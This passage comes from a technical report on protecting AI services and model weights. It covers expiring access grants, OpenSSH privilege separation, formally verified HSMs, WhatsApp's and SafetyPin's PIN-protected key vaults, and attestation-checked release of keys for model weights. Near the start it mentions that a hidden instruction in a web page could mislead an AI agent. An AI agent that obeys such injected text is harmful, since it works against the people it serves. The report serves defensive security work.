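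Serial numbers are awkward for a service that runs many copies of a model, because each enforcer has to record which numbers it has seen. Neuman and colleagues point out that Kerberos services which share a key must also share this record, or an attacker can use the same authenticator once at each service. In an AI service, the scheduler chooses a copy only after the request arrives, so the client can't name the enforcer in advance. The operator can name a group of enforcers that share a record, or have the client request the grant after the scheduler has chosen, which adds delay. An enforcer that restarts and loses its record must reject every grant issued before the restart until the last of them has expired.

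Santhanalakshmi Ganesan adds a counter that rises with each signature. If a service receives a number no higher than the last, it revokes the key, because somebody may have cloned it. The design also takes the service's name from the live network connection and never from the AI agent, because a hidden instruction in a web page or message written by a stranger could make the agent name the wrong service.

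Agents also pass work to other agents, which need grants of their own. In *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025), a working system of signed permissions that a machine can check without a network, the final permission in a chain of grants is the intersection of all the permissions along it. If an agent that may use models A and B requests B and C for a helper, the helper gets only B. Kerberos applies the same rule to time, so a new ticket never expires later than the one the user presented to get it.

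### A five-minute grant

Suppose a provider has vetted a customer for restricted cybersecurity work. The customer receives a grant at 12:00 that expires at 12:05. At 12:01 an attacker takes over the serving stack and copies the grant, but he cannot reach the verifier or the enforcer.

If the grant has all the fields above, he gains little from it. He can read the customer's prompt and the model's answer if they pass through the stack unencrypted, and he can withhold or change the answer. He can't switch to another model or tier, and he can't run a different prompt because its hash would not match. If the enforcer didn't record serial numbers, he could rerun the customer's prompt until 12:05, at the customer's expense.

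A provider that prefers not to contact the verifier for every request could leave out the request hash and the one-use limit, so that a single grant covers all of the customer's work for five minutes. The attacker could then use the grant to send his own prompts at the restricted tier for the remaining four minutes, which allows 240 prompts at a limit of 60 requests a minute. The provider can prevent this without extra calls to the verifier by having the client sign each request and the enforcer check the signature, because the attacker has the grant but not the client's private key.

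After 12:05 the copied grant is useless, and the attacker can't obtain another in the customer's name. But he is still inside the stack and can copy a new grant from each active customer. If grants are reusable and don't require client signatures, he therefore always has somebody's access. Expiry helps once the operator has evicted him, because every grant he copied stops working within five minutes. By contrast, a provider key copied from a LiteLLM gateway works until somebody notices and cancels it.

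Expiry also sets the delay in revocation. If the operator cancels the customer's access at 12:02, the verifier refuses new grants immediately, but the existing one works for another three minutes. In the worst case the verifier issued a grant just before the cancellation. If *L* is the lifetime and *d* is the difference between clocks that the enforcer tolerates, the longest delay is

*L* + *d*

Neuman and colleagues recommend that Kerberos tolerate clock differences of up to five minutes. A five-minute grant could then work for ten minutes, so quick revocation at an AI service requires well-synchronized clocks. If the clocks match perfectly, the customer renews each grant as it expires, and access is cancelled at a random moment, the cancellation takes effect after an average of *L*/2, or two and a half minutes for a five-minute grant.

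Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the verifier. If *N* customers are continuously active and each grant lasts *L* seconds, the verifier has to issue *N*/*L* grants a second. For 10,000 customers, that is about 33 a second with five-minute grants, or one every three seconds with the eight-hour tickets that Project Athena used. If each grant is tied to a specific request, the verifier has to sign one for every request, whatever the lifetime. A short lifetime also makes the service more fragile. With five-minute grants, all customers lose access within five minutes if the verifier goes down.

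Steiner and colleagues described ticket lifetime as a tradeoff between security and convenience, because a person had to retype a password when the ticket expired. A customer's program can renew a grant by itself, but only if it keeps its long-term key accessible. The Kerberos standard describes this as an even greater risk than holding a long-lived ticket. It instead provides renewable tickets, which the holder must periodically exchange for new ones. At each exchange, the authentication server can check a list of stolen tickets and refuse to renew any that appear on it. The standard recommends that ordinary tickets last at most a day and that holders be able to renew for up to a week. The revocation delay then depends on the time until the next renewal, not on the full week. Hardware that holds the client's key and never releases it makes frequent renewal less risky, though malware on the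 client's machine might still use the hardware to sign.

An operator could shorten the delay further by sending the enforcer a list of cancelled grants. Unlike expiry, which works without any message, the list may have to travel through the compromised stack, where the attacker can drop it. Kuri's system has the same limit because it represents a revocation as another signed statement, and a machine that never receives that statement keeps accepting the old permission.

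The grant's expiry depends on a clock that the attacker can't set. If he can stop the enforcer's clock before the expiry time, the grant never expires. The enforcer can avoid relying on a clock by issuing a random challenge that the verifier has to include in the grant. The enforcer accepts each challenge only once and discards it when the connection closes, so an old grant can't match a new challenge.

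A grant's expiry doesn't stop work that has already begun. If a grant expires at 12:05, a coding agent that the enforcer admits one second earlier might run for hours. The operator can limit this by having the enforcer require a new grant at intervals, or by capping how much text the model may produce on one grant.

### Releasing a key

When a server can't work without a key, as with encrypted weights, the verifier can block access by withholding the key and needs no enforcer beside the model. But it can't take a key back after releasing it. If a server receives a key at 12:00 and an attacker takes over at 12:01, the attacker can copy the key from memory. Setting the key to expire at 12:05 wouldn't prevent its later use, because the holder would have to delete it. The provider can re-encrypt its stored copy of the weights with a new key, but that doesn't help if the attacker has already copied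 them, and they stay valuable for as long as the model does. Changing keys works better for data that constantly arrives, such as customers' prompts, because a stolen key then opens only the prompts from one period.

### Performing the operation inside the boundary

A verifier that performs the operation itself never hands over anything reusable. OpenSSH has used this design for more than twenty years. Its server needs administrator rights to check passwords and start a session in a user's name, and a private key to prove its own identity. Originally, the process that handled each connection had these rights and the key while it exchanged data with strangers on the internet, so one programming error could give a stranger control of the machine.

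Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. An unprivileged process handles the network traffic and can see no files except an empty directory. A privileged process, the monitor, holds the powers. A login then proceeds as follows:

1. The unprivileged process hashes the values that it has exchanged with the client and asks the monitor to sign the hash. The monitor returns the signature and keeps the private key.
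2. The unprivileged process passes on the user's name and password. The monitor checks them against files that only it can read.
3. If the password is right, the monitor starts a new process with that user's rights, and the session continues there.

An intruder who controls the unprivileged process can ignore the monitor's rejection of a wrong password, but this doesn't give him a user's rights, because only the monitor can start a process that has them.

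An intruder could instead try to get the monitor to sign data for him. The monitor limits this by tracking the login's progress and accepting only requests that fit the current stage. At the start it accepts one request for the key exchange parameters and one for the signature, and it shuts down if it receives any other. During the initial login an intruder could therefore get one signature per connection on a hash of his choice, which is much less than the key itself would give him. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* similarly lets each key sign at most once when a client asks the server to prove that it holds its keys.

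To make the split, Provos and his co-authors changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the variation between measurements. Counting outside libraries, 32% of the code still ran with privileges, so they roughly estimated that two thirds of future errors would no longer give an intruder extra powers. This assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, and nobody knows whether they are. Five serious flaws that others had found in OpenSSH or its libraries provide better evidence. Provos and his co-authors argue from the location of each flaw that the split would have prevented an intruder from gaining administrator rights. For two of the flaws, the official security advisory listed privilege separation as a solution.

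OpenSSH *release 10.0* (2025) divided the program further by moving the code for user authentication into a separate program, `sshd-auth`, which shares no memory with the code for the rest of the connection and unloads after the login. The stated aim is to isolate the code that strangers can attack before they log in. This separation confines exposed code, whereas an isolated verifier protects secrets and decisions from exposed code. An AI service needs both, because a verifier also has to read messages from strangers.

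In an AI service, this design suits small operations. The verifier can sign a grant without revealing the signing key, or add a provider's API key to an outgoing request so that the gateway never sees it. If inference also ran inside the boundary, the trusted part would have to include the accelerators and the software that runs the model, which would remove most of the advantage of keeping it small. For inference, it is more realistic to combine a grant with a small enforcer.

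### Choosing the boundary

An operator can separate the verifier from the serving stack in several ways, which differ in what the operator has to trust and in what they cost:

| Boundary | What the operator must trust, besides the verifier's own code | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The operating system and everyone with administrator rights on the machine | Very little hardware or delay, but some redesign of the software |
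| Virtual machine | The hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines) and whoever runs the host | Memory and a second operating system to maintain |
| TEE | The processor's maker, its firmware and the attestation system | Suitable processors, and a new list of approved software with every update |
| Separate machine | Its operating system, its administrators and the parser for its network messages | Hardware, a network delay for each check, and spare machines in case of failure |
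| HSM | The manufacturer, the device's firmware and the people who configure it | A specialized device with a fixed set of operations |

Running the verifier as a separate process gives too little protection against an attacker who controls the whole serving machine. Provos and colleagues assume that the operating system's interface is secure, but an intruder with administrator rights can read the monitor's memory. If the verifier runs elsewhere, a process boundary inside it can still keep the code that reads incoming messages away from the signing key. A virtual machine protects the verifier from an intruder in a neighbouring virtual machine, but not from one who controls the host. A TEE is meant to protect it from both.

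Putting the verifier on a separate machine keeps it from sharing a processor with the attacker. But if the same administrators' passwords open both the verifier and the login server, or both run software with the same flaw, a break-in at one can lead to a break-in at the other. Juels and Rivest therefore suggest giving the honeychecker different administrators or a different operating system. They also want it connected to the login server by a dedicated line or an encrypted and authenticated connection.

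Santhanalakshmi Ganesan ranks ways of protecting a key in four levels, so that a service can require a minimum level for risky actions. The lowest level is ordinary software, followed by the operating system's key store and then dedicated security hardware, such as an HSM. At the top level, a TEE holds the key and also isolates the program that uses it. The ranking is based on the protection of the whole system, so it doesn't show that a TEE guards a key from theft better than an HSM does.

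The difference matters because a verifier's policy is usually a program on an ordinary computer, even if its signing key is in an HSM. An intruder who controls that program can have the HSM sign a grant for anyone. To protect both the policy and the key, an operator could run the policy in a TEE or on a separate machine and keep the key in an HSM that accepts requests only from there. An intruder in the serving stack would then need a flaw in the policy program to get a false grant.

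## What does isolation guarantee, and how far can that be proved?

An attacker who controls the serving stack can send an isolated verifier any message, but he can't reach the data inside it. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) describes an attacker in this position as having "only query access" to a hardware security module, which means he can only call the operations the module offers. What he can achieve depends on which operations the verifier offers and whether it performs them correctly.

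A well-designed verifier supports four claims about this attacker:

| Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| He can't read the secrets that the verifier stores. | No operation returns a secret, and the device doesn't reveal one through its timing or error messages. |
| He can't forge a grant. | The signing key never leaves the verifier, the verifier decides from its own records, and the enforcer has the right public key. |
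| He can't exceed the limit on guesses. | The counter is inside the boundary, a power cut doesn't undo it, and he can't restore an old copy of it. |
| He can't rewrite the log unnoticed. | The verifier keeps a fingerprint of the log, and somebody outside compares the two. |

A device with no "read key" command can still leak its key through its behaviour. Athalye's examples include a module that fills the unused bytes of its replies with leftover memory, and a processor that takes longer to multiply some numbers than others, so its signing time depends on the key.

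A genuine grant can also be wrong. If the verifier signs a grant because the server reports that the customer has passed vetting, an attacker who controls the server doesn't need to forge anything. The vetting record has to reach the verifier by a route the attacker doesn't control.

The log can stay on the server's ordinary disks. The verifier keeps only a digest, a running hash that it updates with each new entry, as attestation does with each stage of software. If an attacker changes or deletes an old entry, the log no longer matches the digest, and anyone who gets the digest from the verifier can detect the change. The attacker can still destroy the whole log. The attacker can also use the model without leaving an entry, unless an enforcer refuses unlogged requests.

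### What isolation leaves open

A verifier admits anyone who presents valid evidence, so it can't stop a thief with a working credential. The attacker can also wait for a legitimate customer to log in and then take over the session, as with the reusable five-minute grant. When the verifier returns a secret to a user who has entered the right PIN, the attacker can copy it in transit unless the verifier encrypts the reply so that only the user's device can read it.

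Isolation doesn't keep the service running either. The attacker can drop every message to the verifier, or use a limit on guesses to lock users out. Faller, Handirk and colleagues explain in *Password-Protected Key Retrieval with(out) HSM Protection* (2024) that WhatsApp's system for backup keys deletes a user's key after ten wrong guesses in a row. An attacker on the server in front of that system could therefore destroy a key by deliberately making ten wrong guesses. A waiting period instead of deletion would avoid the permanent loss but allow more guesses. At five a month, the attacker would have 600 in ten years.

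### What a guess limit is worth

A six-digit PIN has 1,000,000 possible values. If the verifier allows ten tries and the user picked the PIN at random, an attacker's chance of finding it is

10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

Suppose that he steals a hash of the PIN instead and tests guesses on his own computer, where nothing limits him. At 10,000 guesses a second he needs at most

1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 seconds

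and 50 seconds on average. A hash that takes a thousand times longer to compute would delay him by little more than a day. The isolated counter therefore turns a nearly worthless secret into a useful one, and this is the largest measurable gain that isolation offers.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is a best case, because people favour birthdays and simple patterns and an attacker tries the most popular PINs first. If the ten most popular PINs belonged to 5% of users, the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen user would be 1 in 20. The limit also applies to each user separately, so an attacker who makes ten tries at each of a million accounts can expect to open ten of them, even if every PIN is random.

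Most designs reset the counter when the user enters the right PIN, which gives an attacker more tries. He can make nine wrong guesses, wait for the user to log in, and make nine more. Against someone who logs in once a day, that comes to 3,285 guesses a year, or about a 1 in 300 chance of guessing the PIN. Backups are safer against this attack because people rarely restore them.

For API keys, the gain is negligible. A thief who stole the hash of a random 32-character key and tested a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in 10^28 of finding the key, so limiting the thief to ten guesses makes no practical difference. A provider can keep plain hashes of such keys in an ordinary database, because a thief who copies it learns nothing useful.

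An attacker who controls the server doesn't need to guess an API key, because he can copy it when a customer sends it or skip the check. Isolation therefore helps an AI service mainly by preventing him from forging grants and by providing an enforcer that won't run the model without one. Limits on guesses matter only where people type short secrets, such as a PIN an administrator uses to approve a request.

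### Proving that a device leaks nothing more

These calculations assume that the device enforces its limit. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a framework for proving this about a complete device, including its processor and software. The paper's main example is a device that stores a backup key behind a PIN.

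A Knox proof starts from a specification, a short program that defines what the device should do. In simplified form, the backup module's specification has two operations. `store` saves a secret and a PIN and sets the count of wrong guesses to zero. `retrieve` refuses if the count has reached ten. Otherwise, if the guess matches the PIN, it returns the secret and resets the count. If the guess is wrong, it adds one to the count and returns an error.

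The real device has only wires, not operations like these. At every tick of the device's clock, a connected computer can set each input wire to high or low voltage and read each output wire. An attacker who controls that computer can send malformed commands, stop halfway through a command, or measure exactly how long a reply takes.

Information-preserving refinement connects the specification to the wires by comparing two worlds:

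- In the real world, the computer is connected to the device. It can use a driver, a program that translates operations such as `retrieve` into signals on the wires, or it can bypass the driver and send any signals it likes.
- In the ideal world, there is no device. The specification answers the operations directly. If the computer sends raw signals instead, a program called an emulator has to produce the replies. The emulator can call the specification's operations but can't see the secrets behind them.

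For an implementation *I*, a specification *S* and a driver *d*, the definition requires that

there is an emulator *e* such that (*I* with *d*) is indistinguishable from (*S* with *e*)

whatever the computer does. The definition limits leaks because an attacker could run the emulator himself. If its replies match the real device at every tick, then the wires tell him nothing that he couldn't have learned from the permitted operations. Any attack on the device would also work on the specification, and the specification allows ten wrong guesses.

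Suppose the device compares PINs one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, the kind of fault that vLLM's key check had. The device then takes longer when more of the leading characters are right. The emulator would have to reproduce that delay, but the specification gives it only whether the whole guess was right. No emulator can therefore match the device, and the proof fails.

To prove that an emulator exists, the developer has to write one. For the backup module, Athalye and his co-authors gave the emulator a copy of the circuit filled with dummy data. When the copy is about to compare a guess with the PIN, the emulator takes the guess from the copy's memory, calls `retrieve` on the specification, and puts the result back into the copy. Knox then checks every reachable state of the two circuits for a difference.

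### The bug in the guess counter

During this work, Knox exposed a flaw that would have removed the limit on guesses. The software added one to the counter after a wrong guess and reset it to zero after a right one. The compiler turned this into code that took slightly longer to record a wrong guess.

An attacker could use that difference by cutting the power at the right moment, when the device had already set the counter to zero if his guess was right but hadn't yet recorded the mistake if it was wrong. If he tried every possible PIN this way, he would eventually enter the right one and reset the counter. He wouldn't know which PIN it was, but he could then make more ordinary guesses, and he could repeat the procedure until he found it.

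The flaw would have been hard to find with ordinary tests. The code did what the specification required, and it met the usual standard for handling power cuts, which is that the device is in a valid state after each one. Athalye and his co-authors fixed the flaw by making both outcomes take the same time. According to Athalye's thesis, the iPhone 5s had a related bug, in which the phone gave its answer before it recorded the attempt.

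The verified module can store several secrets, each with its own PIN, delete a secret, and report status. It consists of 2,670 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and 190 lines of software. The proof took 470 lines. Knox also verified a password hasher and a token that generates one-time login codes. In the token, it found a division whose duration depended on secret data. In the hasher, it found a circuit that could receive an unintended command at start-up if uninitialized hardware held a particular value.

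### Parfait and public-key signatures

Knox couldn't handle public-key signatures, the operation that a grant needs most. It compared the specification with the circuit in one step, and the mathematics of signatures made that step too large for its automatic solver.

*Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, which divides the step into smaller ones. Parfait relates five descriptions of the same device: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, its assembly code, and the circuit with the software installed. The method relies on a proof that information-preserving refinement is transitive, meaning that if *A* refines *B* and *B* refines *C*, then *A* refines *C*, with the two drivers combined. Different tools can then handle different steps, and developers can reuse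 a cryptographic library and compilers that others have already verified.

The team used Parfait to verify a second password hasher and a device that signs messages with ECDSA, a standard signature method. Each ran on two processors. One was Ibex, which comes from an open-source security chip project and wasn't designed for verification. Moving the devices from Ibex to the other processor took two hours and ten lines of new proof.

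| Device | Core specification | Hardware | Software | Proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup (Knox) | 32 lines | 2,670 | 190 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher (Knox) | 5 | 3,020 | 240 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
| One-time code token (Knox) | 10 | 2,950 | 360 | 830 | 0.9 hours |
| Signer on Ibex (Parfait) | 40 | 13,500 | 2,300 | about 810 | 80 hours |
| Signer on PicoRV32 (Parfait) | 40 | 3,000 | 2,300 | about 810 | 100 hours |

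The specifications leave out the definitions of standard cryptographic functions. A reviewer can read 40 lines carefully, but can hardly do the same for nearly 16,000 lines of hardware and software.

The verified signer makes only 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial modules, although those have different processors and software. Most of the gap comes from the verified compiler, since the same device made 8.1 signatures a second with an ordinary compiler. A service that renews grants every five minutes for 10,000 customers would issue about 33 grants a second, which would require about 30 verified signers or three of the faster commercial modules.

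### What the proofs don't cover

Both frameworks assume that the attacker acts only through the connected computer. They don't cover attackers who open the device or measure its power use, temperature or radio emissions. The proofs also apply to a description of the circuit, so they can't rule out a fault or a deliberate change introduced during manufacture.

A Parfait proof is only reliable if certain software is correct, including the proof checkers, the solver, two compilers and the program that converts the circuit into a form the tools can analyse. An argument on paper, which no computer has checked, connects the separate proofs. The method works for the simple processors in many security modules, but Athalye and colleagues write that extending it to Intel and AMD server processors, which reorder instructions as they run, would take new ideas. A verifier in a TEE on such a processor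 therefore can't yet have a proof of this kind.

The proofs also do not show that the specification is right. The signer's specification has one operation to load the keys and another to sign a message, and it signs any message it receives. If an AI service used this device to sign grants, an attacker who could send it messages could get it to sign a grant for himself, and the proof would still hold. An adequate specification would also have to cover the customer's signature, the list of permissions, the expiry date and any human approval. Neither framework has been applied to a device with such a policy, and operators change the policy more often than any other part.

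Related work eases some of the restrictions. Knox required devices to behave predictably, and Zhao (2024), in an MIT master's thesis, extended the definition to devices that generate true random numbers. According to an abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public archive, K2 separates communication, storage and work on secrets so that developers can verify software and hardware independently. These are all research prototypes, and commercial security modules don't come with proofs of this kind.

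Even a perfect version of the Knox backup module is vulnerable to the attack that matters here, a compromised server. The user's PIN travels to the module through the server, so an attacker who already controls the server when the PIN is sent can read it instead of guessing it. Fixing this requires a better protocol between the user and the module.

### WhatsApp's backup vault

WhatsApp has used such a protocol at large scale since 2021. Users can encrypt their message backups with a random key and store that key in a vault made of HSMs, protected by a password. WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021) describes a front-end service that handles connections and logins, with the vault behind it. A serving stack and an isolated verifier are separated in the same way.

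The vault uses OPAQUE, a protocol that lets a user prove knowledge of a password without revealing it to the server. It is unrelated to Opaque Systems, a company that sells confidential-computing software. WhatsApp's slides for the Real World Crypto conference in 2023 describe how a user recovers a key:

1. The user's phone chooses a random number *r* and sends α = H(password)^*r*.
2. The HSM takes one try off the user's allowance. It then returns β = α^*K′*, where *K′* is a secret that it keeps for this user, and signs the reply.
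3. The phone removes its random number by computing β^(1/*r*) = H(password)^*K′*. From this value and the password it derives its own keys.
4. The phone and the HSM complete a key exchange, which works only if the password was right. The HSM then restores the allowance and sends the backup key in encrypted form.
5. The phone decrypts the backup key with the keys from step 3.

An attacker on the front-end server sees α and β but can't test a guess against them, because the random number hides the password in α and he would need *K′* to compute what a guessed password should produce. He has to query the HSM, and each query uses up a try. The HSM avoids the iPhone's mistake by lowering the allowance before it responds, so he can't save a try by interrupting it afterwards.

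The phone must also verify that it is connected to a real HSM, because an attacker could otherwise set up a false one with no limit on guesses. WhatsApp builds the vault's public keys into its app, while Messenger, which shares the system, receives them over the network. According to Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026), Meta and Cloudflare, a separate company, both sign each set of Messenger keys, and Cloudflare logs them. Meta has also promised to publish evidence of how it sets up each new group of HSMs. It sets up a new group at most once every few years. The HSMs are spread across several data centres, and changes require a majority of them, so losing one doesn't lose the keys.

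Outside review supports the design. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2021) describes an audit in which three consultants spent 35 working days on the project, covering the architecture, the OPAQUE software and the management of the HSMs. An audit of that length can't guarantee that every mistake was found.

The other is a mathematical analysis of the protocol, which Davies and colleagues published in 2023. As Faller and colleagues summarize it, Davies and colleagues proved most of the security one would want against an attacker who controls WhatsApp's server. They also found a weakness in how the system authenticates users, which lets a corrupt server redirect a login to a different stored record. The proof assumes that nobody can break into the HSM and covers only the protocol, not the code or hardware.

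Faller and colleagues object that this assumption makes most of the protocol unnecessary. If the HSM is unbreakable, the phone can simply encrypt the password to the HSM's public key, and they prove that a protocol of this kind is secure. OPAQUE's more elaborate mathematics pays off only if the HSM fails. They therefore worked out the best protection possible at three stages of failure:

| What the attacker has | Best possible protection |
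|---|---|
| The server | He gets ten guesses per user. |
| The server and copies of the HSM's user records | He can test guesses without limit, but only for users whose records leaked. |
| The server and the whole HSM | He can test guesses without limit for every user, but still has to guess each password. |

Once the records leak, a six-digit PIN again lasts only 100 seconds against guessing, while a long random password still holds. Faller and colleagues expect WhatsApp's protocol to come close to the best protection in all three cases, but they have proofs only for their own three designs. Two of these use ordinary encryption, and one of them also copes with leaked records. The third copes with a fully compromised HSM and is simpler and more efficient than WhatsApp's protocol. All three designs fix the problem of redirected logins.

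None of this protects users from the app itself. Meta writes the software they type their passwords into, and a malicious version could send a password anywhere.

### SafetyPin

Another response to a broken HSM is to use many of them, so that breaking a few gains the attacker nothing. Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, in *SafetyPin* (2020), start from the backup systems of companies such as Apple and Google. In these systems, a phone typically encrypts its backup key to five HSMs, any one of which can recover it. This protects against hardware failure, but a thief needs only one of the five, and each HSM holds the keys of millions of users. Outsiders can't tell a stolen HSM from one that has broken down. In their model of such a system, each HSM also counts guesses separately, so a limit of ten guesses per HSM would give an attacker 50 in total.

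SafetyPin splits the backup key into 40 shares, any 20 of which can rebuild it, and encrypts each share to a different HSM out of a few thousand. A hash of the user's PIN and a random value determines which 40 HSMs are used. The phone never sends the PIN, but shows that it has it by contacting the right HSMs. An attacker without the PIN doesn't know which HSMs to break into.

The design tolerates the compromise of one HSM in 16. At that rate, a group of 40 would contain 2.5 compromised HSMs on average, and the attacker needs 20. If the compromised HSMs are spread at random, the chance that a particular group contains at least 20 is about 3 in 100 trillion. An attacker can do better by choosing which HSMs to compromise after studying the encrypted backups, and the paper's security proof covers this case too. With a few hundred HSMs or more in the system, compromising one in 16 gives the attacker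 little better odds than guessing the PIN.

Guesses are harder to count in this design because each wrong PIN leads to a different group of HSMs. SafetyPin therefore records every attempt in a shared log, and an HSM does nothing until it has proof that the attempt is in the log. The company that runs the service stores the log, and the HSMs keep only its digest. At each update, every HSM checks a random sample of the changes, about 4% of them in a system of 3,100 HSMs. Even if an attacker controls the company's servers, the chance that all the honest HSMs miss a forged change is below 1 in 2^128, which makes rewriting the log practically impossible. Users can also watch the log for attempts on their own backups.

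The prototype ran on 100 SoloKeys, small security keys that cost $20 each, and a recovery took 1.01 seconds. This time excludes encryption between the phone and the HSMs, which would add about 0.3 seconds, and a wait of several minutes for the next log update. Dauterman and colleagues estimate that 3,100 such devices could handle a billion recoveries a year and withstand the compromise of about 194 of them. The devices would cost only $62,000, but the system would need 50 to 100 times as many as existing systems use. Each device would spend over half its time replacing its own keys, and each phone would download about 2 megabytes of new public keys a day.

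SafetyPin's HSMs destroy their ability to decrypt a backup after it is recovered, but an attacker who breaks into them during the recovery can still get it. Anyone who watches which HSMs a phone contacts can work out the PIN afterwards, which matters because people reuse PINs. A thief who has seen the user type the PIN can also recover the backup, although the log records the recovery. An AI service could adopt the split key and the shared log more easily than the hidden choice of HSMs, because that choice depends on a secret that a person remembers, and a server requesting a decryption key has no such secret.

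## How can a verifier decide which machines may decrypt the weights?

A server that needs the weights usually presents an attestation report as its credential, since it can't type a PIN as a person would. If it used a password stored on its disk, anyone who copied the disk would have the password too, and the password wouldn't show what software the server runs. A key service, a program that stores keys (often in an HSM) and uses them according to a policy, checks the report and decides whether to release the key that decrypts the weights. For the most sensitive models, several people may also have to approve the release.

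### Releasing a key, step by step

The protocol below follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by an AI security company and the model developer, and adds checks from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. It uses two keys. A data key *D* encrypts the weights *W*, and a wrapping key *K* encrypts the data key:

*C* = Enc(*D*, *W*)

*X* = Enc(*K*, *D*)

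*K* never leaves the key service. The encrypted weights *C* and the wrapped key *X* can go into ordinary cloud storage, because neither can be decrypted without *K*. The weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, far too much to send through an HSM, so the key service encrypts only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes. If the owner replaces *K*, only the data key needs to be re-encrypted.

1. The model's owner uploads *C* and *X* and gives the key service a policy that lists the approved software, firmware and hardware settings.
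2. The host machine starts a protected virtual machine. The hardware measures each stage of software as it starts.
3. The virtual machine asks the key service for a fresh challenge *n*.
4. The virtual machine creates a one-time key pair and keeps the private key *sk* in protected memory. It asks the processor for a report that includes *n* and the public key *pk*. The GPU produces its own report.
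5. The virtual machine sends the reports and *X* to the key service.
6. The key service checks the reports against the policy.
7. If every check succeeds, the key service recovers *D* from *X* and returns Enc(*pk*, *D*).
8. The virtual machine uses *sk* to recover *D*, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

In simplified form, the processor's report is

*R* = Sign(*chip key*; *software measurement*, *firmware version*, *debug state*, *H*(*n*, *pk*))

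All these messages pass through the untrusted host. An attacker there can copy them, but he can't recover *D* because he has neither *K* nor *sk*. He could still store the reply from step 7 until a quantum computer can break its encryption. Corvex (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, protects this exchange with a method designed to resist quantum computers, on the grounds that some weights may stay valuable for decades.

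A key service outage affects weights differently from short-lived grants. Servers that have already loaded the model keep running, but no server can start or restart. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for the system to fail closed if a report doesn't match the policy.

### What goes wrong without each check

Each check in step 6 blocks a different attack:

| Check left out | What an attacker could do |
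|---|---|
| Signature chain back to the manufacturer | Write a report himself for a machine that doesn't exist |
| List of revoked chip keys | Sign reports with a leaked key that the manufacturer has already cancelled |
| Fresh challenge | Resend an old report, if he has since stolen the one-time private key that goes with it |
| One-time public key inside the report | Forward an approved machine's report with his own public key and receive *D* himself |
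| Software measurement | Start his own program in a genuine protected virtual machine and have it copy the weights |
| Firmware version | Run the approved software on a processor with a known security hole |
| Debug state | Switch on debugging and read the protected memory |
| GPU report | Attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights from its memory |

The one-time key is easy to overlook because the report is genuine even when the attack succeeds. A signature proves that an approved machine produced the report, but it doesn't prove that the same machine will receive the reply unless the report also identifies the key that can open the reply.

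The processor and the GPU also have to be in the same machine. If the key service checked their reports separately, an attacker could combine a report from an approved virtual machine with one from a protected GPU elsewhere. NVIDIA binds both reports to the same challenge, which rules out old reports, but an attacker could still forward the challenge to another GPU. The approved software therefore has to obtain the GPU's report over an encrypted connection to the GPU it will use.

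Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a working version for Intel processors. Their secret was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes a public model. The adapter's owner releases its key only if four conditions hold:

genuine report ∧ acceptable platform ∧ approved software ∧ matching connection

The prototype handles the last condition slightly differently from the protocol above. The report contains a hash of the challenge, the public key of the encrypted connection, a session number and the role of the party on the other end. If the hash matches, the owner sends the key over that connection. The role is included because customers also check the machine before sending it prompts, and a customer's connection must not carry the owner's permission to load a model.

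Li and colleagues started the approved system three times and altered versions twice, changing the program or its start-up settings. Both altered versions failed the check before anyone sent them a secret. The altered program still gave the approved program's name, but the owner relies on the measurement instead. These five starts show that the check works against simple tampering, but they are little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

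The rented cloud machine failed the firmware check because it reported its processor's security status as `OutOfDate`, and the strict policy required `UpToDate`. Li and colleagues had to relax this rule to run their experiments, though they kept the checks on signatures, revocation and debugging. A model's owner could easily face the same problem, because the cloud company decides when to update the firmware. The owner can then refuse to run the model there or accept a machine with known weaknesses, though any such exception should have an end date.

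A machine can also pass every check and then load the wrong file. If the software verifies a model file, closes it, and reopens it to load it, an attacker who can write to the disk could replace the file in between. Li and colleagues prevented this by loading the model from the same bytes in memory that the software had just checked. A read-only disk image also works. The encryption of the private weights should also detect changes, or an attacker could damage or alter the model without reading it.

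These protections slowed the prototype only slightly. At a steady pace, inference through the service took 0.94% longer than running the same model directly in the same protected virtual machine. This figure excludes any slowdown from the protected virtual machine itself, and the model had only 0.6 billion parameters and ran without a GPU.

### Who decides what software is approved?

A software measurement is a hash, so somebody has to decide which hashes go into the policy. An attacker who controls the build system can add a few lines of code that copy the weights, and the owner may then approve the resulting hash as the new release. Attackers similarly got in through LiteLLM's build system and published malicious versions of it.

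Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Several parties can then build the software separately and compare hashes. An attacker would have to compromise all their build systems, or the source code or tools they share. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final disk image. Where this isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, which is slower and less certain.

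The comparison is especially useful when two companies distrust each other. The customer can't rule out a hidden function that copies prompts if the model's owner alone builds the software, and the owner can't rule out one that copies the weights if the cloud company builds it.

An approved image should also contain as little as possible. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the image should leave out unnecessary packages and interactive administrator access, and any emergency access needs separate approval. An administrator who could log in after the key release could read the weights without changing the measurement.

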